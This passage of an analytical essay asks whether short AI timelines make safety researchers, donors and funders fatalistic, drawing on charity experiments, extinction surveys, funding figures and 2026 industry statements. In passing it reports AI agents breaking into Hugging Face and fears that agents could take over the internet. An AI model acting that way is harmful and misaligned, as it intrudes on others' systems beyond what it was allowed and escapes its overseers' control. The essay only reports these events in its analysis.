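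The health campaigns also had remedies to recommend, such as condoms, which greatly reduce the risk of HIV if people use them correctly. Nobody can yet make such a definite claim about a method for controlling AI that is much more capable than people. Campaigners who want the benefit of an efficacy statement without making false promises have to claim less, for example that a law on reporting incidents would let governments learn of failures that companies now keep to themselves. Roniger's experiment suggests this could help, since people who believed regulation would work were more supportive of an AI agency.

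People have also had decades to form opinions about climate change and nuclear war. Participants in the 63-country experiment rated their belief in climate change at almost 86 out of 100, so the gloomy messages were frightening people who already accepted the danger. Far fewer people accept that transformative AI is close. Much of the public may feel as little threatened by AI as homeowners did by radon, and so, in Witte's terms, have no fear to control. Fatalism is more likely among people who already expect transformative AI soon and think it dangerous, such as safety researchers, but the research on fear appeals provides little evidence about them. Of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples, 145 consisted of university students.

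Climate change and most illnesses also allow for partial success. A world that misses the 1.5°C target can still avoid 2°C, and a 60-year-old smoker can still gain years of life by quitting. Campaigners can therefore truthfully answer anyone who says it is too late. An AI takeover that killed everyone would allow no partial success. People could still lower its probability slightly, but they couldn't observe a fall from 30% to 29%, even afterwards, whereas they can notice a cooler summer or a clear scan.

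Nuclear war has the same all-or-nothing character, and people have worked to prevent it for generations. Each decade without one has given them some reason to think that treaties, deterrence or luck could hold for another. Someone who expects transformative AI within three years has to decide whether to continue before she can get that kind of encouragement.

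## Studies of how perceived effectiveness changes giving and priorities

Donors to ordinary charities also have to give before they see much evidence that their money helps. Someone who sends $50 to a charity abroad rarely learns what her money did, so she relies on what she believes the charity can achieve. If people fund what they think will work, evidence that a charity works should make them give more. Economists and psychologists have tested this, mostly with appeals for poverty and disaster relief.

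### Telling donors that a charity works

In *The Effect of Effectiveness*, Karlan and Wood (2014) analysed 34,673 letters that the American charity Freedom from Hunger sent to past donors in 2007 and 2008. The charity advises small lenders in poor countries, and a randomised trial in Peru had found that its business training helped borrowers. Some donors read about Sebastiana, a poor widow in the Andes who had received a $64 loan and some training. For others, chosen at random, the charity replaced the end of her story with a paragraph about the research. The 2008 letters told a different woman's story and gave figures from the trial, such as 16% higher profits for women with access to the programme.

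Overall, reading about the research had no detectable effect on giving. Those who read about it were 0.4 percentage points less likely to give and gave $1.92 more on average, but chance could easily explain both differences.

Karlan and Wood then looked separately at people who had given within the past year, who were probably more likely to open the letter. Those who had previously given $100 or more gave $12.98 more on average if they read about the research, which is about 14% of the average for that group. Those who had given smaller sums became 1.4 percentage points less likely to give, down from a rate of about 27%. Less frequent donors showed no significant change, and J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment* suggests that they may not have read the letters.

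Karlan and Wood explain the difference with two motives for giving. Altruists care about what their gifts achieve, and a more effective charity does more good with each dollar. Other donors want the "warm glow" of having given, whatever the result, and statistics may weaken the feeling a story creates. Sixty-four of the gifts were exactly one dollar, which might not cover the cost of processing them.

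The result for large donors is uncertain, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from $1 to $25. Karlan and Wood tested two outcomes in each of four groups, and eight such tests have up to a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false positive. Wood and Karlan (2017), in the summary published with their data, state that large donors also became more likely to give, but the 2014 figures put that increase at 2.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Small donors may have been put off by the loss of the text that the evidence replaced, rather than by the evidence itself. In the 2007 letters, the evidence replaced a thank-you to "caring people like you" and Sebastiana's own words about her children.

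Everyone in the experiment had also given to the charity before, so many of them presumably thought it worked. Reassuring such people is different from persuading someone who thinks a cause is hopeless. Research on charity ratings gives a hint about donors who haven't made up their minds. Karlan and Wood cite Baris Yoruk's finding that an extra star from the rating service Charity Navigator raised donations to little-known charities by 19.5% but had no effect on donations to well-known ones. Most people have never heard of any AI safety organisation, so information about one might affect them more than information about Freedom from Hunger affected its regular donors.

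### How little donors expect charities to differ

Donors have little reason to look for evidence if they think all charities achieve about the same. When researchers asked 168 Americans how much more the best charities for the world's poorest people achieve per dollar than average ones, the median answers were between 1.5 and 2 times as much. The median was 100 times among 45 experts on global poverty and 50 times among 861 effective altruists.

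Correcting the mistake changed what people said they would do with an imaginary $100. They couldn't keep the money, and had to choose between giving it all to a highly effective charity and sending $40 of it to an average one. About 38% of those who read that the better charity was 1.5 times as effective gave it everything, compared with 56% of those who read that it was 100 times as effective.

Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020), in *The many obstacles to effective giving*, found that donors misunderstand which charities do the most good and also lack the motivation to choose them. Even after learning that one charity was a hundred times more effective than another, 44% of participants divided the money between them. Caviola et al. conclude that people consistently give effectively only when they have both the facts and the motivation.

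Caviola and colleagues (2014), in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, found that people choosing between two charities side by side based their choice on cost-effectiveness. People who see only one charity have nothing to compare it with, so they tend to give more weight to things that are easier to judge, such as the charity's administrative spending.

AI safety donors have trouble judging effectiveness even when they can compare two projects. A malaria charity can estimate how many deaths it prevents per $1,000, but nobody can count the AI takeovers that a research group has prevented. Donors who want to fund what works may therefore rely on the researchers' reputation or the size of their office budget.

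### The people a gift cannot reach

Most of the AI risk work a donor can fund would reduce the danger but leave much of it in place. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015), in *Pseudoinefficacy*, studied how people respond when they can help someone but not others. They gave 94 Swedish students 70 kronor each and a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. Some students read about one hungry child, either Rokia or Moussa. Others read about both children and learned that their money would go to only one of them. Students who read about both gave 20.2 kronor on average, about a quarter less than the 26.5 given by those who read about one.

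Västfjäll and colleagues call this pseudoinefficacy, the illusion that your help is ineffective because it can't reach everybody. But the students who read about both children didn't clearly believe that their gift would achieve less. They rated its chance of making a real difference at 2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.4 in the other group, a gap small enough to be random. They did feel significantly less good about giving. It is also unclear whether any students gave real money, because the paper describes coins and a sealed envelope but later calls the donations hypothetical.

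The other experiments measured feelings, usually by asking people how much warm glow they would expect from helping. In a sample of 543 Americans, the average was 54.9 out of 100 for helping one child shown alone, 50.8 if the picture included another child they couldn't help, and 47.1 if it included six such children. When Västfjäll and colleagues replaced the six children with abstract shapes, warm glow no longer fell. When they used unpleasant pictures instead, including one of a shark, it fell about as much as it did with the children.

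Beliefs about tractability can't easily explain the effect, since nobody thinks that the shark makes a donation to a hungry child less useful. A bad feeling from one source seems to weaken a good feeling from another. If that also happens with AI, a frightening account of the danger could reduce donations from readers who still believe that safety work helps, and better arguments about tractability might not restore those donations. But only the experiment with 94 students connects these feelings to giving.

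People also consider the share of a problem they can solve, even when the number of lives is the same. In earlier research that Västfjäll and colleagues describe, people were less willing to send clean water that could save 4,500 lives to a refugee camp of 250,000 than to one of 11,000. In another study, people supported an airport safety measure that would save 98% of 150 lives at risk more strongly than one that would save 150 lives.

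This makes it harder to raise money for lowering the chance of extinction from 30% to 29%, which leaves almost all of the danger in place. If two of the 30 percentage points came from the theft of AI models, and better security would halve them, a campaigner could truthfully say either that the work halves the danger from theft or that it removes a thirtieth of the total danger. The research suggests that the first description would raise more money.

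### Giving more as a goal comes near

Donors can more easily see how much their gift contributes when a campaign has a target. In *Goal gradient in helping behavior*, Cryder, Loewenstein and Seltman (2013) followed 209 people seeking small loans through the website Kiva. Lenders supplied 6.7% of the target per hour while a loan was less than a third funded, and 12.8% per hour once it was more than two-thirds funded. However, visitors could sort loans by popularity, so the faster funding might also have come from a better position on the page.

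Cryder and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 13,500 people who had stopped giving to a disaster relief charity. Some learned how close the charity was to its fundraising target for a piece of equipment, while others received an appeal for the same equipment with no figure. Learning that the charity had reached 85% of its target raised the share who gave from 0.5% to 1.17%. If the groups were equal in size, that is an increase from about 11 people to about 26. Learning that it had reached 10% or 66% made no detectable difference.

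The 10% result counts slightly against fatalism, because people who learned that nearly all the work remained didn't give noticeably less often. But so few people gave in any group that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop.

Donors may prefer a campaign that is nearly complete because it is more likely to succeed. To rule out this explanation, Cryder and colleagues asked 183 Americans to imagine Sheila, a schoolgirl who has to sell 100 candy bars and is certain to sell them all by the end of the day. People were more willing to buy one when she had two left than when she had 32. Cryder and colleagues report that people also expected a purchase to have more impact and bring them more satisfaction when two were left.

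But if Sheila is certain to reach her goal, one person's purchase doesn't change whether she reaches it, however many bars are left. So people responded to a feeling of impact that had little to do with their marginal effect. Donors on the fundraising website JustGiving also like to give the exact amount that completes a target, even though the charity keeps the money either way.

Distance can have a similar effect. Chicago Booth's *How Charities Can Get an Edge* describes six studies in which people expected a donation to do more for nearby recipients, and graduates gave more to their old university when they lived closer to it or when it only seemed closer.

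Because AI safety has no agreed endpoint, an organisation would have to set its own target, such as the last $20,000 needed to hire an engineer. Such a target might attract donors who find the larger problem discouraging, but it wouldn't show that hiring the engineer is a good use of their money.

### How the public ranks preventing extinction

Surveys about extinction test more directly whether hopelessness explains low support. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 92.4% of 185 Americans said humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. In another of the paper's samples, 66.9% of 568 Americans leaned towards agreeing that society could meaningfully reduce the risk this century. Strict fatalism about extinction therefore seems rare, at least in survey answers.

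Most people still didn't rank preventing extinction first. In March 2024, Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues by importance. Preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Its rankings varied more than those of any other issue, and more than random rankings would have, so many people must have placed it near the top or bottom.

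The wording of the question makes a large difference. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans how important it was to fund work against extinction compared with other areas of government, such as education and health care. The average answer was 5.4 on a scale where 4 meant equally important and 7 meant much more important. People may find it easier to rank preventing extinction above "other areas of government" than to move health care down a list.

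Some people also gave conflicting answers. In Coleman and colleagues' sample of 185, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. The researchers also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be for that to be true. The median answer was 30%, while the median estimate of the actual likelihood was 5%, and 71.4% named a threshold higher than their own estimate. At least a third of the sample must therefore have agreed that reducing the risk should be the highest priority while also implying that extinction wasn't likely enough to justify it.

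### Trying to change the ranking

Coleman and colleagues tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In one, with 1,000 Americans, some participants first said how likely a threat to a city of a million people would have to be to become the top priority. This made the much greater stakes of extinction more obvious, and the median threshold for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%. But when participants weighed extinction against five other issues, such as healthcare and education, those who had considered the city gave almost the same answers as those who hadn't.

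Coleman and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't base their priorities on such thresholds, but the experiment can't rule out that people who changed their minds about the threshold also changed their priorities. The city question raised the share of people whose own estimate met their threshold by about 12 percentage points. If each of those extra people had moved a full point towards extinction on the seven-point scale, the average would have risen by 0.12. It rose by 0.10, with a margin of error of about 0.18 either way.

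In the other experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by its size. The training lowered their estimates of the chance of extinction (the median was 5%, compared with 12% among people who had no training) but didn't change their priorities.

The untrained groups in the two experiments differed far more from each other than from the trained groups. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive scores mean favouring work against extinction, the untrained group that had just read about a risk that would kill everyone averaged 0.54. The one that had just estimated how likely extinction was averaged −0.68. The order of the questions may therefore have affected priorities more than either lesson did.

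Neither experiment changed how much people thought anyone could do about extinction. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they measured beliefs about tractability only roughly. Someone who answers that humanity can reduce the risk "at least slightly" may think the reduction is too small to be worth the cost, doubt that anyone can find the right actions, or think a temporary reduction is pointless because extinction is bound to happen eventually. Too few people hold strict fatalism for it to explain why extinction came sixth, but these milder doubts could be part of the reason.

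### What people say the world should pay

Coleman and colleagues also asked the 185 Americans what share of the world's income should go to reducing extinction risk. The median answer was 11%. Participants thought the world was already spending 2%, which would be more than $2 trillion a year.

The survey question didn't specify how much the money would reduce the risk, so 11% isn't a willingness to pay in the economist's sense. It also covered every cause of extinction, not only AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner calculate that a planner facing an immediate 10% chance of extinction from AI should give up at least 70% of consumption every year to remove it. That figure is again for eliminating the risk completely, while survey respondents had to imagine what 11% would achieve.

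A survey could measure the effect of tractability by offering the same people two programmes. One would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 4%, and the other from 5% to 4.9%. Someone who pays for results should offer up to ten times as much for the larger reduction. If she offers $50 for each, she is probably paying to support a good cause, and a better estimate of what safety work achieves wouldn't change her offer much. Research on warm glow suggests that many people would offer similar amounts for both.

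### Hopelessness as an excuse

People may also call a problem hopeless because they don't want to pay to address it, and the surveys on climate change couldn't rule this out. Randomized experiments can, because a donor's willingness to give doesn't affect whether she receives a letter about research or a reminder that a campaign is near its goal.

The charity experiments contain a possible sign that people use doubts about effectiveness as an excuse not to give. Information about effectiveness had a clear effect when people had to divide an imaginary $100 between two charities, but no average effect on Freedom from Hunger's donors, who could keep their money. Only the donors could save money by doubting the evidence. But the results may also differ because a hundredfold difference is far more striking than a 16% rise in profits, and because many of the letters to donors probably went unopened.

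The answers about extinction suggest the opposite. People who didn't want to rank it highly had an easy excuse, that nothing could be done, but only 7.6% of those asked chose that answer. Perhaps they didn't need an excuse, because answering a survey doesn't require them to give anything up.

A researcher could test whether people use pessimism as an excuse not to pay by describing the same AI safety programme to everyone and changing only who funds it. Half of the participants would read that a tax on people like them would fund it, and the other half that a foreign billionaire had already offered the money. Everyone would then estimate the programme's chance of success. If those who faced the tax gave lower estimates, their reluctance to pay must have made them more pessimistic.

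### The whole problem and one person's share

Worley's belief that people can succeed together but not alone may be common. Coleman and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how far different groups could meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction if they wanted to. The average rating was 5.8 for governments, 4.9 for companies, about 4 for social movements and non-profit organisations, and 3.0 for typical citizens.

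These beliefs could easily affect voting and giving in different ways. A person who thinks that only governments can prevent an AI catastrophe has a reason to support regulation but not to donate to a research group. She would seem fatalistic to someone who looked only at her donations. Telling her that the problem is solvable wouldn't change her behaviour, because she already thinks so. She would need to hear how her money could help, perhaps by paying for a campaign for government action.

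Small chances make effectiveness harder to judge. Suppose that a $1 billion programme would lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, and that each dollar contributes equally. A $100 gift then lowers the risk by one in a billion, which saves eight lives on average if eight billion people are alive. Two donors could agree on all of this, yet only the one who thinks of the gift as saving eight lives would be likely to give, because one in a billion sounds like nothing.

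A large foundation has less of this problem because it may be able to pay for the whole programme. Coefficient Giving, the American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, uses tractability along with importance and neglectedness to choose causes. A funder of that size can partly determine how tractable a problem is, because if no organisation works on a promising idea, it can pay someone to start one.

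A foundation may reject a cause as intractable because nobody knows how to solve the problem, because nobody suitable has applied for a grant, or because its staff have no time to assess the applications. Only the first would be a reason for other funders to stay away. Forethought's doubts about spending tens of billions of dollars quickly, for example, don't imply that the next million would be wasted.

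Foundations can make excuses too. Staff who dislike a cause can't easily deny that a catastrophe would kill many people, or that few funders are working to prevent it, but they can always lower a tractability estimate that nobody can check. A foundation could guard against this by having staff write down the estimate, and what would change it, before they discuss whether to fund the work. If estimates tend to fall only after the board has lost interest, staff are adjusting them to fit a decision already made.

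## What researchers, funders and companies did as timelines shortened

A foundation's grants show what it believes better than its tractability estimates do, because staff can lower an estimate without drawing attention. If short timelines made people fatalistic, those who held them should have put less money and work into AI safety as transformative AI seemed closer. Both grew a great deal between 2022 and 2026, although changing forecasts were only one reason.

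### Money and staff

The biggest change was at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

The head of this grantmaking gives a shortened personal timeline as one reason for the increase. The foundation has also changed how it works. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. One team plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the others plan for a range of dates. The foundation's largest AI safety grant,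 $160 million, will pay to start an alignment research organisation called Resolution. This suggests that the foundation doesn't think it is too late for new research organisations.

Estimates of funding for the whole field depend heavily on what they include. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts the 2024 total from all sources at $111.2 million, which is less than Coefficient Giving says it committed by itself. That total includes only $63.6 million from Coefficient Giving, and using the foundation's own figure would raise it to about $216 million. The original total also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

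Coefficient Giving's $1 billion commitment covers more than one year of spending because it includes multi-year grants, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The funder also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, but *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) gives Redwood's figure as $36 million.

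Staff numbers have grown more slowly. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the number of full-time-equivalent staff in technical research rose from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, while the number in other work, such as policy, rose from 100 to 500. The total grew by about 40% a year. These numbers are probably too low, since a reader named organisations that the count had missed.

| Year | What the source counts | Amount |
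|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Staff in technical and other AI safety work | 400 |
| 2024 | AI safety grants from all the sources in the tally | $111.2 million |
| 2024 | Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million |
| 2025 | The same commitments | $351 million |
| 2025 | Staff in technical and other AI safety work | 1,100 |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving's commitments, as it expected after August | over $1 billion |

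Coefficient Giving also directed more money to all causes in 2025, over $1 billion in total, which was more than 50% above the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If the figures were exactly $1 billion and 50%, its giving to everything else rose by about 30% while its AI safety commitments more than doubled. General growth therefore explains part of the increase in AI safety funding, but AI safety's share of the total also rose.

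### Money from AI shares

Many of the largest new pledges come from people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that each was worth $3.7 billion, which made the pledge worth about $21 billion. A few weeks later, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the figure at $37.8 billion. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

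The founders promised the same 80% each time. The pledge's value rose more than fivefold because investors paid more for the company, so the increase doesn't show that the founders became more hopeful about safety work or more worried. The pledge also isn't specifically about AI safety. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about it, he was worried that extreme concentrations of wealth would "break society".

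Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the November valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company had said little about which causes the fund would support, according to *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026), but it had ruled out lobbying and political giving. That excludes some of the work that people with short timelines consider most urgent.

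Donors who expect charities to receive much more money soon can have reason to give earlier, even if they think transformative AI is 40 years away. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats, argued that if a lot of money will reach his favourite charities next year, his own donations are worth more now. Coefficient Giving similarly argues that organisations need time to hire and expand, so money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years, when far more may be available.

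New wealth can also make people look more fatalistic than they are. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. An employee who expects the decisive moment to come in 2027 may want to give everything immediately but be unable to. In a list of grants from 2026, she would look the same as someone who gave nothing out of despair.

Some approaches to safety may receive little of the money. According to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, groups campaigning to stop AI development are unlikely to receive much from Anthropic's staff. Someone who believes only a pause can help could therefore see no improvement in the work she cares about, even if total funding grows quickly.

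### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signers wanted the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The statement had 1,134 signatures that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 five days later (Willison, 2026).

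The open letter from frontier lab employees in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* gives a short timeline as a reason to act. The signers write that leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition pressures each company and country not to slow down alone. A public list of names can help with this problem because it shows people who would otherwise stay silent that others are ready to act.

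O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, writes that he signed the statement simply because he agreed with it. He believes everyone he knows who signed was sincere and says they find the situation disturbing, so for him at least, fear accompanied action.

Most signers had little to lose by signing, however. Amodei signed too, so his employees weren't defying their boss. The signers also asked for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown. Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees by November, so most people at these companies evidently didn't sign. Some may think nothing would help, but others may see no danger or prefer not to sign public letters.

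### "An extra year or two"

In September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers use the time to make their systems safer. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as AI systems increasingly helped to build their successors, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet.

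Amodei also says he didn't support a slowdown in 2023 because he thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so he didn't see what they would do with the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he considered the models a "gold mine" for research. In his view, safety work became more tractable because advanced AI was closer. Ord's argument about nearsightedness implies this for research on specific problems, while a fatalist would expect the opposite.

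Other leaders responded quickly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also backed the essay. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". Alberto also mentions the suspicion that the essay was marketing for Anthropic's coming share sale.

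On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation and some voluntary steps (Amodei, 2026). He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the people who build and govern AI can change the risk. This is close to a direct denial of fatalism. But he also runs an AI company whose existence he would have to justify if he believed the risk was fixed, and he still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

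### How much time the commitments buy

Among its voluntary steps, Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using a new model to develop later ones, and would postpone one large training run by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time such delays would gain.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
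|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using new models for AI research, throughout the rapid advance | about 2 weeks for fully automated AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| Six-week delay to one training run, while other research continues | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 60–90-day wait, which Amodei proposes for legislation | about 2 months for fully automated AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

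These are medians from very uncertain distributions, and Lifland thinks the figure for the training run is slightly too low. Even so, a two-week delay is only about 4% of a year, and Amodei had asked for an extra year or two. Lifland wants a far longer delay than Amodei does. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China.

Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators' access has also fallen short of the promise. Companies have let evaluators in but haven't shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

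None of this looks like fatalism, because a company that thought safety work was useless would have no reason to delay a training run, except perhaps to improve its reputation. But the commitments are much smaller than the stated danger seems to justify. A company can believe that slowing down would reduce the risk and still do little of it, because it would lose business to rivals that carried on.

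Lifland's proposals are a better test of whether short timelines lead to fatalism, because his forecasts are among the shortest and he has little to gain from a slow response. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek a deal with China. His fallback, if China insists on racing, is to resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind, while looking for ways to slow China down.

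### Reports of despair

The best-known report of despair among safety advocates is *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), published in The Atlantic in August. Wong spoke to Nate Soares of MIRI and Dan Hendrycks, who both lead organisations that try to prevent AI from wiping out humanity. Soares had stopped putting money into his retirement account because he didn't expect the world to be around when he needed the money.

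Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* describes people like these as moving towards "a sort of fatalism". Soares told Wong that "We've run out of time" to develop good enough technical safeguards, which left only raising the alarm. But someone who raises the alarm must think that other people could respond. Although Soares had given up on technical safeguards and on his pension, he went on to promote a book and speak to audiences such as the one at Harvard.

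His decision not to save for a pension is weak evidence about his effort, just as low saving was weak evidence of resignation to nuclear war, because someone can stop saving and still work 80 hours a week to prevent the catastrophe. The decision does suggest that he believes what he says about the danger, since he will be poorer in old age if he is wrong.

Resignations from AI companies are also easy to misread as fatalism. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left his research job at Anthropic because he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. He explained his reasons publicly, and his warning drew wide attention to the danger. Someone who believed nothing could help might have stayed for the salary or left without saying why.

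Worley comes closer to fatalism, though he still writes to his political representatives. These accounts show that people with short timelines sometimes abandon projects, careers and savings. But the accounts come from people who chose to speak publicly, and someone who has lost all hope may see little point in writing an essay or talking to a journalist.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI is an example of pessimism redirecting work rather than ending it. For most of its history, it worked mainly on the technical problem of making advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky's 2022 "death with dignity" essay came from that period. By 2024, MIRI expected to put policy and communications ahead of research. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for the general public that called for stopping the development of superintelligence.

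Soares's remark about running out of time suggests that the decline in MIRI's technical research reflected a change of approach rather than fatalism. A treaty could add the years that a technical solution still needs, so someone who has lost hope of finishing the research in time has a new reason to work for the treaty. The same reasoning applies whenever one approach could give another more time to succeed.

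A faster route can still be less likely to succeed. MIRI has to persuade competing governments, and the reactions of Trump and Xi to a much milder proposal show how hard that could be. Its change of strategy shows that its leaders thought politics offered better odds than research, but those odds could still be low, for example 1% instead of 0.1%.

MIRI was pessimistic about research, but it probably also moved towards politics because politics had become more promising. Far more people began to take AI seriously after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which classifies events in the field's history, reports that governance funding rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of the events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety work grew to about 60%. So much of the field moved from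 theory to experiments on real AI systems, while MIRI, which had given up on a technical solution, moved from theory to politics.

A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean less work, however. If theory fell from 67% to 6% of a field that had grown 20-fold, there would be almost twice as much of it as before.

### The incidents of 2026

The most visible actions of 2026 came soon after a frightening event. OpenAI revealed its agents' part in the Hugging Face hack on 21 July, and the employees published their letter a week later. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called the hack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later said that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

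The hack could have affected people without changing their timelines. It made an abstract danger concrete, as it did for Engagious's focus groups, and it exposed specific problems that companies could fix, such as weak test environments. Someone who still expected transformative AI in 2040 could have signed the letter for either reason. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, state lawmakers called the recent incidents a "warning shot" and urged the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe. Their argument relied more on what AI systems had already done than on any forecast.

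Amodei names both faster progress and the hack as reasons for his essay, so we can't tell what he would have done after only one of them. The same is true of OpenAI's pause. Coefficient Giving's commitments had already doubled in 2025, well before the hack, so its record is better evidence of the effect of shorter timelines than the letter or the essays are, although the prospect of new money affected its commitments too.

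Funding can also fall for reasons unrelated to despair. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its charitable fund stopped paying promised grants, and lawyers later sought to recover money it had already given out. Some safety organisations lost funding that year because of fraud, but a researcher who looked only at annual totals could have mistaken the cause for despair.

### People who left

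Totals also don't show how many people gave up. The estimated number of AI safety staff rose by 700 between 2022 and 2025. This could mean that 700 people joined and nobody left, or that 900 joined and 200 of the original 400 gave up. In the second case, the field would have lost half of its longest-serving staff.

Surveys of morale can also mislead if they reach only people who still work in the field. Suppose 1,000 safety researchers adopt shorter timelines, and 200 despair and quit while the other 800 work 10% longer. A survey of those who stayed would suggest that short timelines make people work harder. But the original group would be doing 12% less work overall, because 800 people working 10% longer do as much as 880 did before.

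People with little hope may also never join safety work. A student who concludes that AI will arrive before she finishes her training, and that nobody can make it safe, may choose another career. Neither counts of safety staff nor lists of resignations would include her. Short timelines may attract other students by making the problem seem urgent. The growth in staff shows that more people were joining than leaving, but not how many people the forecasts had discouraged from joining.

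### Following the same people

To find out whether short timelines cause fatalism, researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly about their beliefs and conduct, including after they leave the field. Each survey should record when they expect transformative AI, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and how much they think their own work and everyone's combined work could reduce the risk. It should also record hours worked, the type of work, and donations as a share of income and wealth. If it recorded only the amount donated, a donor whose stock had tripled in value could double her donations and seem more committed while giving a smaller fraction of her wealth.

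Knowing the order of events would help to distinguish the explanations. If people lose faith in safety work shortly after their timelines shorten, and only later cut their hours, that would fit fatalism. If they cut their hours first, they may have changed their beliefs to justify the decision. If they move from research to politics but still think safety work is as tractable as before, they are doing triage.

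A survey like this would still not separate the effects of forecasts from those of incidents, because both reach everyone at about the same time. Researchers could partly solve this by giving a random half of the participants a careful summary of a new forecast a few weeks before the rest. METR's November estimate, which brought Lifland's forecast forward, would have been a good opportunity. Both halves would see the same news and own the same kinds of shares, so a difference between them would be due to the summary.

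The small size of the field limits what such an experiment could find. If half of the 1,100 people counted in 2025 took part, and their weekly hours typically varied by about ten hours, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about two and a half hours a week. It would be much worse at detecting resignations. If 10% of people normally quit in a year, it would probably miss an increase to 15%, and it would detect an increase to 18% only about four times in five. Many people in the field also follow the forecasts so closely that they would have read the new one before the researchers could send it.
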